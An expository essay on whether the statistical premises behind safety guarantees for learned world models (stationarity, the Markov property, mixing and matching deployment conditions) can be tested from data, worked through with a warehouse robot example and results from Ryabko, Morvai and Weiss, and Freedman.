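# Whether the Premises of Statistical World-Model Guarantees Can Be Tested from Data

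## What a guarantee on a learned model assumes

A world model is a mathematical model of how a system and its surroundings change over time. Engineers who want a safety guarantee for a robot, a vehicle or some other automated system can calculate the chance of harm inside such a model, and the result applies to the real system to the extent that the model is right. Sometimes they can derive the model from physics, but often they have to learn it from records of the system's past behavior. A guarantee on a learned model therefore requires conditions on those records and on the world that produced them, for example that the system still behaves as it did during the recording. Such a condition is a premise, meaning that the guarantee depends on it but does not establish it.

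The proposal to rely on such guarantees in AI safety comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their scheme has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world outside it, a safety specification that sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. They ask that the model cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification. They also grant that engineers may be unable to write an accurate model by hand when a system deals with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, and that a machine will then have to learn it.

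Dalrymple and colleagues argue, in part, against plain testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million without any, and the usual 95% upper bound is three failures per million. The inference no longer holds if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A world model learned from the same miles is open to the same objection. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world may be too complex to model by saying that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That seems right, but those beliefs can still be false when they are explicit.

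### From a record to a guarantee

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a transition law that gives the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard construction for engineers who know the states and actions but not the probabilities. The engineers record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. To estimate the probability of a next state, they divide the number of times it followed a particular state and action by the number of times that state and action occurred. They treat the first number as binomial, meaning the number of successes in a given number of independent trials with one unchanging probability, and put a confidence interval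 around the estimate. Together the intervals form a confidence set of transition laws. The verifier computes the worst result that the policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) could have under any law in the set.

Suppose a warehouse robot always takes the same action in one state, the approach to a certain junction. Its operators decide in advance to record 10,000 visits to that state, and 100 of them end in a collision. The estimated collision rate is 1%, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. A 99% interval extends about 2.58 standard errors to either side, from 0.74% to 1.26%. The 99% Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, runs from 0.76% to 1.29%.

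*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), a paper on safety filters for agents with unreliable sensors, explains why Clopper–Pearson is preferred to the Wilson interval. Clopper–Pearson's coverage holds at every sample size and for every true probability, whereas Wilson's can fall short, especially near 0 and 1. Clopper–Pearson gives a wider interval, but at 100 collisions in 10,000 visits the two agree on the upper end to two decimals. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder method that ignores how rare collisions are, would put the upper end at 2.6%.

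The operators fixed the number of visits beforehand. If they had instead kept recording until the interval looked narrow enough, the 99% would no longer apply. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the usual intervals, recomputed indefinitely as data arrive, can be certain to exclude the true value at some point. They find this mistake in most earlier work on verifying such models by sampling. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, which is valid at all sample sizes at once. This corrects the procedure, but no choice of interval can correct a false premise about the world.

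The verifier now uses the upper end of the interval, 1.29%. If a delivery takes the robot through the junction ten times, the worst-case chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − 0.0129)¹⁰, or about 12%, compared with 9.6% using the point estimate. A full model has many intervals, and every one must contain its true probability, so Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted error δ equally among all combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 10,000 combinations. An overall δ of 1% then allows each interval an error of one in a million, which raises the upper end of the robot's interval from 1.29% to about 1.6%.

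If the premises hold, the procedure produces a set of transition laws that contains the true law with frequency at least 1 − δ over repeated data collections, and whenever it contains the true law, the real system performs at least as well as the worst case in the set.

The δ covers only the risk of an unrepresentative sample, not the risk of a false premise. If operators are only 80% sure of their premises, the certificate will still show 99%. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. Using this formula requires a value for ε, which counting transitions does not provide.

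### The premises and the steps that use them

**Stationary transitions.** The binomial step treats all 10,000 visits, from the first day to the last, as trials with the same probability of collision. This is legitimate if the transition law does not change over time. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this premise formally, together with the Markov property: the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and fresh random noise, and the noise is independent of everything that came before. The operators also rely on this premise when they apply the bound to next month's deliveries.

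A stationary process is a random sequence whose joint probabilities are the same from any starting time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this condition from stationary transitions, which require only that the transition law stay the same over time. A robot that leaves its charging dock every morning is near the dock early and could be anywhere in the warehouse later, so its path is not a stationary process, even if the chance of a collision at each junction never changes. A new policy would also change the path but could leave the transition law unchanged. A stationary Markov chain has stationary transitions, but the converse can fail. The binomial step requires only stationary transitions, so evidence that the robot now visits a junction more often is not evidence against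 the premise.

The **Markov property** means that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Kueffner and colleagues rely on this property when they treat each state-action pair as its own stream of independent draws, although the data come from connected paths. A construction that *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018) takes from a 1961 work by Billingsley shows why this works. It uses a table with one row per state, each filled in advance with independent draws from that state's transition law. A path starts in some state, moves to the state named by the next unused entry in that row, and repeats the process from there. This path behaves exactly like a Markov chain. The outcomes that follow visits to a given state can therefore be treated as independent draws, even when all the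 visits belong to one long run.

If collisions depend on the speed of approach and the recorded state leaves speed out, the transitions in the junction's row do not come from a single probability distribution. Verification also requires the Markov property, because the ten-passage calculation multiplied one-step probabilities as if nothing carried over from one passage to the next.

**Mixing, or independent runs.** In the table construction, the number of entries used from each row still depends on chance. A process is mixing if events far apart in time are nearly independent, and its mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. A robot whose movements mix slowly may spend the whole recording in one aisle and leave most rows unread. This doesn't affect the interval for the junction, because the operators waited for 10,000 visits, but it does affect a model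 of the whole warehouse. Many guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. Schnitzer and colleagues assume that their transition samples are independent and identically distributed, and Kueffner and colleagues assume that the algorithm can return the system to its initial state at any time.

A guarantee about averages over whole runs depends numerically on the mixing time. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) bound the expected return of a learned policy with a safety margin proportional to √(τ/T), where τ is the mixing time and T the number of recorded trajectories. On a simulated running robot, they tried fixed values of τ from 1, which amounts to treating the data as independent, to 1,000. Other things equal, the margin at 1,000 is about 32 times the margin at 1. They estimate τ from how quickly the correlation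 between successive rewards fades, and note that overestimating it only loosens the bound, while underestimating it makes the bound too tight. As a sensible precaution, they compare several signals and keep the largest estimate so far, but every estimate would miss a slow dependence that doesn't show up in any recorded signal.

**Deployment conditions that match the data.** The last step is to apply the model's bound to the system in use. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, call it "a trivial assumption" that the trajectories sampled in training represent those the same policy will meet in deployment, though how much has to match depends on the guarantee. Theirs concerns whole trajectories, so the whole distribution of trajectories must stay the same. A guarantee on the transition law requires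 less, because a different starting point changes how often the robot reaches the junction but not the collision rate there. Schnitzer and colleagues' construction assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to state-action pairs with no data, which reflects the operators' lack of knowledge about them.

A guarantee assumes that the law that generated the data also holds in deployment, and that the recorded state means the same thing in both. Wibowo and colleagues list five things that can differ between training and deployment: where the system starts, how it observes, how it carries out its policy, how the world responds, and how it receives rewards. Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states, and that both assumptions fail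 as the policy changes with further learning. His example is a delivery agent that discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that are absent from its data drive through it.

Individual methods add their own premises. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that move through continuous space and states its premises unusually completely. It assumes that the noise is independent across the coordinates of the state, identically distributed over time and independent of history, and that the samples are independent. It also assumes that the engineers know Lipschitz constants, which cap how far the next state can shift when the current state or the control input shifts a little. The confidence level of the final guarantee is conditional on all of these premises.

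Another common assumption concerns transitions that never occur in the data. A Clopper–Pearson interval cannot prove that a transition is impossible, however many visits pass without it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this limitation, and its experiments therefore assume that either the possible transitions or the smallest non-zero transition probability is known. If the robot had never collided in its 10,000 visits, the 99% interval would still extend up to 0.05%. That may be tolerable for a day's work, but over an unlimited number of visits, any fixed collision rate above zero makes a collision certain.

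### Null, alternative, level and power

A statistical test compares a null hypothesis with an alternative, which is a set of other possibilities. The test's level is the highest probability that it rejects a true null. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null when a given possibility in the alternative is true, so power depends on which possibility that is. Suppose the null is that the robot's collision rate is exactly 1%, and the level is also 1%. With 10,000 visits, the test rejects the null about 97% of the time if the true rate is 1.5%, but only about a quarter of the time if it is 1.2%.

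Kueffner and colleagues build some of their confidence sets by testing each candidate value for a transition probability against the alternative that the probability is something else, and keeping the values that the test does not reject. The robot's interval is likewise the set of collision rates that a test would not reject after 100 collisions in 10,000 visits. It includes both 0.8% and 1.2%, which cannot both be the true rate, so failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it.

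A test is consistent if its answer becomes correct as the data grow without limit. Given the premises, consistent tests exist for a collision rate. As data accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks until it excludes any particular wrong value. If the statistician also slowly lowers the significance level, the test eventually stops rejecting the true value.

Statisticians usually test a premise by making it the null hypothesis, for example that the transition law does not change or that earlier history adds no information beyond the current state. The test's level then limits how often it rejects a true premise, which suits a researcher who does not want to announce a change without good cause. When safety is at stake, the more dangerous error is to accept a guarantee whose premise is false. How often that happens depends on the test's power, which can be calculated only for a specified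 violation of the premise.

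## What unlimited data could settle

Suppose the operators of the warehouse robot could record it forever. The record would settle some premises and leave others open, depending on which possibilities the operators consider. Mathematicians have proved much of this in theorems about records that grow without limit. These theorems rarely give a record length that is enough in practice, so they set an upper limit on what testing could achieve.

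### Every test needs an assumed alternative

Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, argues that no test can compare a hypothesis with the bare claim that it is false. In his example, a statistician cannot test the hypothesis that the data are independent draws from one bell curve against "anything else", because that includes a probability distribution certain to produce exactly the observed data.

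The same problem arises with the robot. Suppose a test accepts the premise of a constant collision rate after 100 collisions in 10,000 visits to the junction. The premise is false if a script determined exactly which visits ended in a collision, because the collision probability was then 1 on those 100 visits and 0 on the other 9,900. But this script always produces the same record, so the test is certain to accept the premise. A test can avoid this error only by rejecting the premise on every record, including those that a constant rate produces. More data do not help, because a script could produce any record, even an endless one.

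The statistician therefore has to exclude such laws in advance. A test can check whether independent draws follow a bell curve, or whether data from a stationary process are independent. But the first test assumes independence and the second assumes stationarity, and if the truth lies outside both the null and the alternative, the result is meaningless. Ryabko concludes that choosing the assumptions is not a mathematical problem, and he recommends assumptions simple enough for people to judge from what they know about the application.

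The usual broad alternative is the set of all stationary ergodic processes. In an ergodic process, the long-run frequency of every pattern converges to the same value in every run. Stationarity excludes the script, whose probabilities depend on the visit number. The robot can still be treated as stationary even though it starts at its dock because, as Ryabko points out, a connected Markov chain with finitely many states behaves in the long run like a stationary one, wherever it starts.

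These theorems describe random sequences without actions. To apply them, the operators have to keep the robot on one fixed policy that depends only on the current state. If the policy had a memory, the log entries would depend on that memory too, even in a world that has the Markov property.

Ryabko also distinguishes several standards of consistency. *Uniform* consistency requires a record length that keeps the rates of both false rejection and false acceptance below a chosen level, whatever process produced the data. He proves that no premise has such a test against all other stationary ergodic processes. *Asymmetric* consistency requires the false rejection rate to stay below a chosen level at every record length, and allows only finitely many false acceptances. *Asymptotic* consistency requires only that the test make finitely many errors of either kind. A safety engineer would want the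 uniform standard, because an engineer using either of the others could not tell when the last false acceptance had happened.

### The Markov property

If the next state depends on more than the current one, engineers can often fix the model by redefining the state to include the last few recorded states. The smallest number of recent states that suffices is the Markov order of the process. Suppose that robots collide 1.5% of the time when they arrive at the junction from the loading bay and 0.5% of the time when they arrive from the charging dock. The order is then at least 2. Unlimited data would show this, because the observed collision frequency for each route would settle at its true value.

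This is why a fixed order is testable. Morvai and Weiss (2005), in *On Classifying Processes*, credit the earliest result to Bailey's 1976 thesis. Bailey constructed a classifier for independent sequences and indicated how to extend it to mixing Markov chains of any fixed order. With probability 1, the classifier's answer is eventually correct and stays correct. Ryabko (2009), in *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes*, proves that the hypothesis "order at most k" has an asymmetrically consistent test against all other stationary ergodic processes with finitely many possible values.

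He obtains the same result for hidden Markov processes with at most k states, where the log records only a function of an underlying chain. A robot whose log omits its speed fits this description if it has only a few speeds. The operators could then test whether some hidden chain with at most k states explains the log, but not whether the hidden variable is speed.

The answer changes if the operators ask whether the process is Markov of *some* finite order, without specifying which. Bailey showed that no classifier can decide this for mixing chains, and Morvai and Weiss extended the result to all finite-order chains.

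For any stationary ergodic process and any length N, there is a Markov chain of order at most N that produces every string of N symbols with the same probability as the original process. The chain picks each next symbol with the probability it has in the original process, given the previous N symbols. A classifier given only N symbols therefore cannot tell the two apart, even if the original process has unbounded memory.

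A process with unbounded memory can also closely resemble any given process on short stretches. Morvai and Weiss take a long string in which blocks of N symbols occur about as often as in the original process, and repeat it forever. Between repetitions they insert single symbols from a source whose whole past determines its next symbol, though no finite part of that past does. A short marker string, which appears nowhere else, identifies the positions of the inserted symbols, and a random starting point makes the sequence stationary. Because the repeated string is very long, the insertions hardly change the frequencies of short blocks, but predicting the inserted symbols still takes unlimited history.

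Now suppose that someone proposes a classifier that is eventually right about every stationary ergodic process. Morvai and Weiss start with fair coin flips, which have no memory:

1. At some length N₁, the classifier must return "finite order" with probability close to 1.
2. They replace the coin flips with a process that has unbounded memory but nearly the same probabilities for all blocks of length N₁. The classifier must return "not finite order" by some greater length N₂.
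3. They replace that process with a Markov chain that matches it on all blocks of length N₂, and wait until the classifier switches back at N₃.
4. They continue in this way, making the disturbances to earlier probabilities so small that the processes converge to a single stationary ergodic process.

On this final process, the classifier is almost certain to return "finite order" at infinitely many of these lengths and almost certain to return the opposite at infinitely many others. It therefore keeps returning wrong answers, whether or not the process has finite order.

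The final process depends on the classifier, so the theorem does not give a single process that defeats every classifier. There is also no reason to expect a warehouse to produce such a process. But an engineer who dismisses it for that reason is relying on knowledge of warehouses, which the record was supposed to make unnecessary.

Morvai and Weiss also prove that no classifier can decide in general whether a process belongs to a larger class, in which the necessary history is always finite but has no fixed bound. A robot whose collision risk depends on the time since its last battery change might belong to this class, because the relevant history reaches back to that change, however long ago it was. If the engineers suspect the battery, however, they can add the time since the last change to the recorded state.

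### Why order estimators do not contradict this

*Order Estimation of Markov Chains* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) constructs an estimate of the Markov order that, with probability 1, eventually equals the true order if the process is a finite-order Markov chain, and otherwise grows to infinity. This consistent estimate may at first seem to get around the theorem.

For each k, the estimator compares how often a given state follows a particular sequence of k states with how often it follows a longer history ending in that sequence. It takes these frequencies from the second half of the record, using only histories that appear in the first half and occur more than n^(1−γ) times in the second, where n is the length of the record. The estimate is the smallest k for which no difference exceeds n^(−β). β is set below (1−γ)/2 so that this tolerance shrinks more slowly than the chance errors in the frequencies.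 If γ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a record of a million steps admits histories that occur more than 1,000 times in the second half, and the tolerance is about 0.063.

This estimate is always finite. If it is currently 7, the order may be 7, or the estimate may grow without bound. To test whether the order is below a limit M chosen in advance, the operators can answer "order below M" whenever the estimate is below M, and their answer will eventually be correct. No fixed limit can test whether the order is finite, because a finite order may be higher than the limit. A limit that rises with the length of the record would eventually give the right answer for every finite order, but by the impossibility theorem it would fail for some process with unbounded memory, whose estimate keeps falling below the limit.

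Under the premises of the previous section, by contrast, a statistician can turn a convergent estimate of a collision rate into an eventually correct yes-or-no answer, because the chance errors of independent draws shrink at a known speed. No single speed applies to all stationary ergodic processes. Morvai and Weiss mention a similar case, the entropy of a process, which measures how unpredictable each new symbol is. Several methods estimate entropy consistently, but no test can always determine whether it is zero or positive.

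The negative result only partly undermines a safety guarantee, because a verifier needs a particular model with a particular state and so only has to check whether the last k recorded states suffice for the k in use. A consistent test for this exists if the process is stationary and ergodic. But if orders 1, 2 and 3 have all failed, the data cannot establish that some longer history would work.

### Mixing

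The α-mixing coefficient at gap m measures how much dependence remains between events at least m steps apart. It is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| over all times t, all events A in the run up to t, and all events B in the run from t + m onward.

Suppose a robot works in two aisles and switches aisle with probability p at each step. The mixing coefficient at a gap of m steps is ¼ × |1 − 2p|^m. For p = 0.1, it is 0.2 at a gap of one step and about 0.027 at ten, and the coefficients at all gaps add up to 1. For p = 0.01, they add up to 12.25. If the robot switches at every step, the coefficient is ¼ at every gap and the sum is infinite. This robot is ergodic, since it spends half its time in each aisle, but it never mixes, because its current position determines its position at any later time.

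In *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021) observe that statisticians often assume mixing conditions but seldom check them. Assuming only that the process is stationary and ergodic, they use a single run to construct estimates that converge with probability 1 to the sum of the α-mixing coefficients, and that grow without bound if the sum is infinite. The method divides the possible values into a grid, replaces probabilities with observed frequencies and searches for the most dependent pair of events among blocks of limited length. The grid becomes finer and the blocks longer as data accumulate. Khaleghi and Lugosi also construct such estimates for the β-mixing coefficients, a stricter measure that is never smaller than α.

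From these estimates they derive a consistent test of whether the sum exceeds a threshold γ. They also estimate the coefficient at each gap and test whether the coefficients stay below a given curve, such as ¼ × 0.9^m. This requires the further premise that the sum is finite, which their data-based methods do not establish.

Khaleghi and Lugosi left open the case of φ-mixing, which replaces the difference above with |P(B given A) − P(B)|. The two differences can be far apart when A is rare. Suppose that a sensor fault occurs with probability 0.001 and raises the chance of a collision an hour later from 1% to 90%. The φ-mixing coefficient at that gap is at least 0.89. For the same pair of events, the difference used in α-mixing is only 0.00089, because it is weighted by the probability of the fault. Without that weighting, φ is hard to estimate, since A may be so rare that the observed frequency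 of B after A is unreliable.

Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, constructs an estimate that converges to the sum of the φ-mixing coefficients for every stationary ergodic process, or to infinity if the sum is infinite. The estimate leaves out conditioning events whose observed frequency is below a cutoff, and the cutoff falls toward zero as the record grows. Yao also proves that the coefficient at each gap can be estimated if the sum is finite, but he does not claim this in general.

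The two-aisle robot shows that these results are compatible, despite an apparent conflict, with a remark in Ryabko's book that mixing assumptions cannot be verified against a general alternative such as stationarity. The robot mixes for every p strictly between 0 and 1, but for a record of any given length, if p is close enough to 1, the robot will almost certainly switch at every step. A robot that always switches produces the same log and never mixes. A test that rarely rejects true mixing must therefore accept this log, however long it is, and so never detects the robot that does not mix.

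Khaleghi and Lugosi test a narrower hypothesis, that the mixing coefficients sum to at most a fixed threshold γ. Values of p very close to 1 no longer belong to the null, because their sums exceed γ. For p = 0.999 the sum is about 125. The test therefore need not accept endless alternation. A rejected process may still mix, because its sum may be finite but above γ, or infinite even though the coefficients fall to zero, as when they fall in proportion to 1/m.

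Safety guarantees usually require the narrower statement anyway. For example, the bound of Zitouni and colleagues uses a numerical value for the mixing time, so knowing only that the process eventually mixes is not enough to apply it. The sum of the coefficients is not a mixing time, so a safety argument that relies on these tests needs a bound expressed in terms of the sum.

### What one run shows about stationarity

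Stationarity is a property of probabilities, but the operators usually have only one run. In *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis*, Shen and Wirjanto (2015) give three conditions that an endless path should meet for a test of stationarity to accept it. First, any pattern of values that occurs once, with each value in some open interval, must recur with a positive long-run frequency. Second, the values must not drift to infinity. Third, long stretches of the path must show the same frequencies as the whole path, which is the path's version of ergodicity.

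Shen and Wirjanto prove that a stationary process produces a path with these properties with probability 1. Conversely, they prove that, under a mild technical condition, a stationarity test with a 5% level applied to successive windows of such a path rejects in at most 5% of them in the long run. No such test can distinguish the path from a typical path of a stationary process. A path that rises forever does not have these properties, nor does one with a peak it never reaches again.

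This gives an endless record some power to refute stationarity, but a finite record has less. If the robot's motor temperature rises throughout 10,000 steps, the process could still be stationary. For example, it could be a sawtooth wave that climbs for a million steps, drops back and starts again, observed from a random point in its cycle. Such a wave would rise throughout a 10,000-step record about 99% of the time. Kom Samo and Roberts (2015), in *p-Markov Gaussian Processes for Scalable and Expressive Online Bayesian Nonparametric Time Series*, make a related point about stationary variation around a trend. If the trend can be any smooth curve, some curve passes through every observation, so no single record can refute the hypothesis.

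Even an endless path cannot prove that a process is stationary. Shen and Wirjanto give the example of a sine wave. The process is stationary if the wave's starting point in its cycle is chosen at random, but not if the wave always starts at the same point, because its distribution then changes from one step to the next. A single path looks the same in both cases.

For the robot, this ambiguity connects the premises of stationarity and the Markov property. Suppose that collisions at the junction are more frequent by day than by night, and that the log omits the time. The operators can say that the transition law changes with the hour, so transitions are not stationary. Or they can treat the clock as a hidden part of the state with a random starting time, which makes the process stationary but means the recorded state lacks the Markov property. The operators cannot tell from the log which description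 is right, but the choice hardly matters, because adding the time of day to the state repairs the model under both. The problem is that a path can pass every test of a stationary process while the model's transition law is wrong for every hour of the day.

One also cannot tell from a single run whether other runs would settle at different frequencies. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is equivalent to drawing one stationary ergodic process at random at the start and following it forever. Suppose that nine in ten robots leave the factory with good wheel bearings and collide 1% of the time, while the tenth has a defect and collides 5% of the time. The log of a good robot settles at 1% and, however long it runs, contains no evidence that other robots would settle at 5%.

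Ryabko treats this as a convenience, since a statistician studying one run can always assume that it comes from an ergodic process. That is reasonable if the guarantee covers only the rest of the same run. If the guarantee covers a fleet, the operators need logs from many robots, or a reason to believe that they all follow the same law.

### Whether two records follow the same law

With logs from two robots, the operators can ask whether both follow the same law. *An impossibility result for process discrimination* (Ryabko, 2008) proves that no procedure can always answer this, even with endless records and even if both laws are stationary and ergodic. The result holds even for B-processes, a smaller class that finite-order Markov chains can approximate in a strict sense. It also rules out the very weak guarantee that the procedure's probability of error goes to zero for each pair of processes.

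Ryabko's proof uses a hidden counter that either advances by one or returns to zero at each step, so it rarely reaches high values. In the first version, the process always outputs 1. Given two records of this process, a good procedure must return "same" with high probability by some time t₀. Ryabko then creates two different processes by changing the output only at counter values too high to reach from zero by t₀. At those values, one process outputs 0 and the other still outputs 1. The procedure must return "different" for this pair by some later time t₁.

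Ryabko then joins the two processes into one with a hidden switch, which determines whether high counter values produce 0 or 1. The switch keeps its setting until the counter climbs even higher, then resets at random. Two independent runs of this process have opposite settings half the time, and when they do, they look like runs of two different processes up to t₁. The procedure therefore returns "different" at t₁ with probability near one half, though the correct answer is "same". He repeats the construction at ever higher counter values to obtain a single process on which the procedure never settles. The switch is like a fault that appears only under rare conditions and then persists for a very long time.

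The theorem bears on stationary transitions because a change in the law divides one record into two parts that follow different laws. Ryabko concludes in his book that no procedure can always tell a record with one change from a record with none if each part can be any stationary ergodic process. But if the operators know that exactly one change occurred, they can locate it by trying every division of the record, except those too near either end, and choosing the one that makes the pattern frequencies on the two sides differ most. The estimated position, as a fraction of the record, converges to the true one, provided each part makes up a fixed share of the whole.

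Other outside knowledge can help. If the operators know that the robot alternates between exactly two laws, say one for each shift, and that each stretch under one law fills at least a known share of the record, they can consistently estimate how many times the law changed and when. All of this applies only to changes during the recording, because later changes leave no trace in the data.

The prospects improve if both records come from mixing Markov chains with finitely many states, which rules out the robot that switches aisle at every step. Such chains forget their starting state exponentially fast, and Ryabko notes that this is enough for an asymptotically consistent test of whether two records follow the same law. But no such test can keep its rate of false rejections below one quarter. Suppose that one robot has stayed in the left aisle throughout its log and another in the right. They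 may follow different laws, or the same law with a switching probability so small that neither has switched yet. In the second case, this pair of logs can have a probability as close to one quarter as we like. A test with a lower rate of false rejections must therefore accept "same law" for this pair at every record length, which is wrong if each robot's law in fact keeps it in its own aisle.

Each test assumes the premise that the other is meant to check. The test of Markov order assumes a stationary process, and the usable test for a difference between two laws assumes finite-state Markov chains that mix. If the operators have no outside reason to believe either premise, they cannot establish both by running one test after the other.

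### Which premises have a consistent test

In the table, "yes" means that the answer is eventually correct with probability 1 if the truth lies in the null or the stated alternative.

| Premise | Assumed alternative | Does a consistent test exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Any premise about the law | Every law that violates it | No |
| Markov of order at most k, with k fixed | All other stationary ergodic processes with finitely many values | Yes |
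| Markov of some finite order | All other stationary ergodic processes | No |
| Hidden Markov with at most k states | All other stationary ergodic processes with finitely many values | Yes |
| Sum of α- or β-mixing coefficients at most γ | Stationary ergodic processes with a larger sum | Yes |
| Sum of φ-mixing coefficients below γ | Stationary ergodic processes with a sum above γ | Yes, by comparing the estimate with γ |
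| Mixing, with no threshold | All other stationary ergodic processes | Not with a low fixed rate of false rejections |
| Ergodic, judged from one run | Stationary processes whose runs settle at different frequencies | No |
| Two independent records follow the same law | Two different stationary ergodic laws | No |
| Two independent records follow the same law | Two different laws, where all the laws considered are mixing Markov chains with finitely many states | Yes, but not with a rate of false rejections fixed below one quarter |
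| No change of law during the record | One change, with a stationary ergodic process on each side | No |

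## What limited data can settle

A consistent test becomes almost certain to detect a false premise as the data grow, but the operators have to decide about the robot after 10,000 visits to the junction, or however many they can collect. They need a test with high power, meaning one that is likely to detect a false premise with that many visits. Power depends on how the premise fails, so much of the argument among statisticians is about how fully the possible failures can be listed in advance.

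### Freedman's case against diagnostics

David Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, argues that tests of a model's assumptions have little power unless someone first narrows the alternatives. Even if the data have smooth distributions, no test has much power against dependence in general. If the observations are also independent, tests still generally lack power to detect that they come from different distributions. In the robot example, this would mean a collision rate that changes from visit to visit, and the scripted log in the previous section is an extreme case.

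Any test of whether collisions are independent can miss very strong dependence. Suppose a test rejects 5% of logs when collisions are independent. If a computer generates a million logs of 10,000 visits each, with independent collisions at a rate of 1%, the test rejects about 50,000 of them. Now suppose a robot's collisions follow one of the million logs, picked at random at the start. The first few hundred visits usually identify the log, and from then on the past determines every collision. This dependence is about as strong as it can be, yet the test rejects only about 5% of the time, as it would for independent collisions.

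A statistician who knew the list could design a test to catch this robot, but that test would miss a robot with a different list. The hypothesis "the collisions are not independent" covers every such list, and no single test has power against all of them.

Freedman concludes that wrong assumptions are a primary source of uncertainty in forecasts, and that this uncertainty is hard to resolve without calibrating the model against outside evidence.

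### The reply of Mayo and Spanos

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos had defended such tests five years earlier, in *Methodology in Practice* (2004). They concede that "the assumptions fail in some way" is too unwieldy an alternative to test. Every test statistic checks for a particular kind of departure from the assumptions, and they want the tester to state which kind. But they argue that a well-chosen sequence of such tests can find the errors that matter for an inference.

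In an example from Mayo and Spanos, an economist predicts the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989 using a secret variable. A straight line explains 99.5% of the variation, and the p-value for the variable's effect is practically zero. These figures are reliable only if the errors are independent and identically distributed. To test this, Mayo and Spanos note whether each year's error is higher or lower than the last, and count the runs of rises or falls. Random errors would produce 23 runs on average. The actual errors produce 18, about two standard errors fewer, with a p-value of about 0.02.

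That result does not show which assumption failed. The model also fails the Durbin–Watson test, which looks for correlation between successive errors, and many modelers would respond by adding a term for correlated errors. The amended model passes the test but still gives the secret variable a large and highly significant effect. Plots of the data show that both series climb steadily, which is the real problem. Once Mayo and Spanos add a time trend and the values of the previous two years, the secret variable, which is the number of pairs of shoes Spanos's grandmother owned, no longer has a significant effect (p = 0.82).

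The robot's operators could make the same mistake. If they find that collisions cluster in time, they may add more past states to the model when the cause is a drifting collision rate. The longer-memory model could pass its test and still give wrong predictions the next month.

One objection is that tests of assumptions have assumptions of their own. Mayo and Spanos recommend putting the tests in a logical order and combining tests that rely on different assumptions. Mayo's *More Auditing* (2018) adds that a test of a distribution's shape should not come first, because it already assumes independent and identically distributed data. It also describes a check on the order of events, which the robot's operators can apply to collisions without knowing the collision rate. If the visits are independent and the rate is constant, all possible orderings of 100 collisions among 10,000 visits are equally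 likely, whatever the rate.

Tests of whether data are independent and identically distributed are easy to get wrong. In *On Frequentist Testing*, Spanos reports a p-value of 0.032 against this assumption for 20 coin flips with 17 heads and 3 tails, which form seven runs of identical outcomes. But seven is the most runs that 17 heads and 3 tails can form, and 560 of the 1,140 possible orderings have that many, so the order of the flips is no evidence against the assumption. The low p-value appears to come from a comparison with a more balanced coin, which would produce more runs.

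Freedman agrees with Mayo and Spanos on a good deal. In *Limits of Econometrics*, he writes that modelers should probably use diagnostics more often, and he asks them to state which assumptions they did not check. Both sides accept that a test has power only against certain departures from a model's assumptions. They disagree about what follows when a model passes. Mayo and Spanos consider a model that survives a well-chosen set of tests adequate for statistical inference, though it may not represent the underlying phenomenon. Freedman wants outside evidence in addition to the tests.

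Mayo and Spanos have the stronger argument in the shoe example, where the trend is obvious even in 35 observations. The premises of a safety guarantee are harder to test, because a departure from them can be large enough to invalidate the guarantee yet nearly undetectable in the data.

### A drift that the test can miss

Suppose the collision rate at the junction is 0.8% in the first 5,000 visits and 1.2% in the second 5,000. The average is still 1%, so the operators can expect about 100 collisions and the same 99% interval as before, from 0.76% to 1.29%. They suspect a drift and compare the two halves with a two-sample test at the 5% level.

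The true difference is 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the observed difference is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000), or about 0.2 points, so the true difference is 2.01 standard errors. The test rejects when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. It therefore detects the drift only about 52% of the time, even though it is designed for the right kind of departure and divides the record in exactly the right place. To detect this drift 95% of the time, the operators would need about 32,000 visits.

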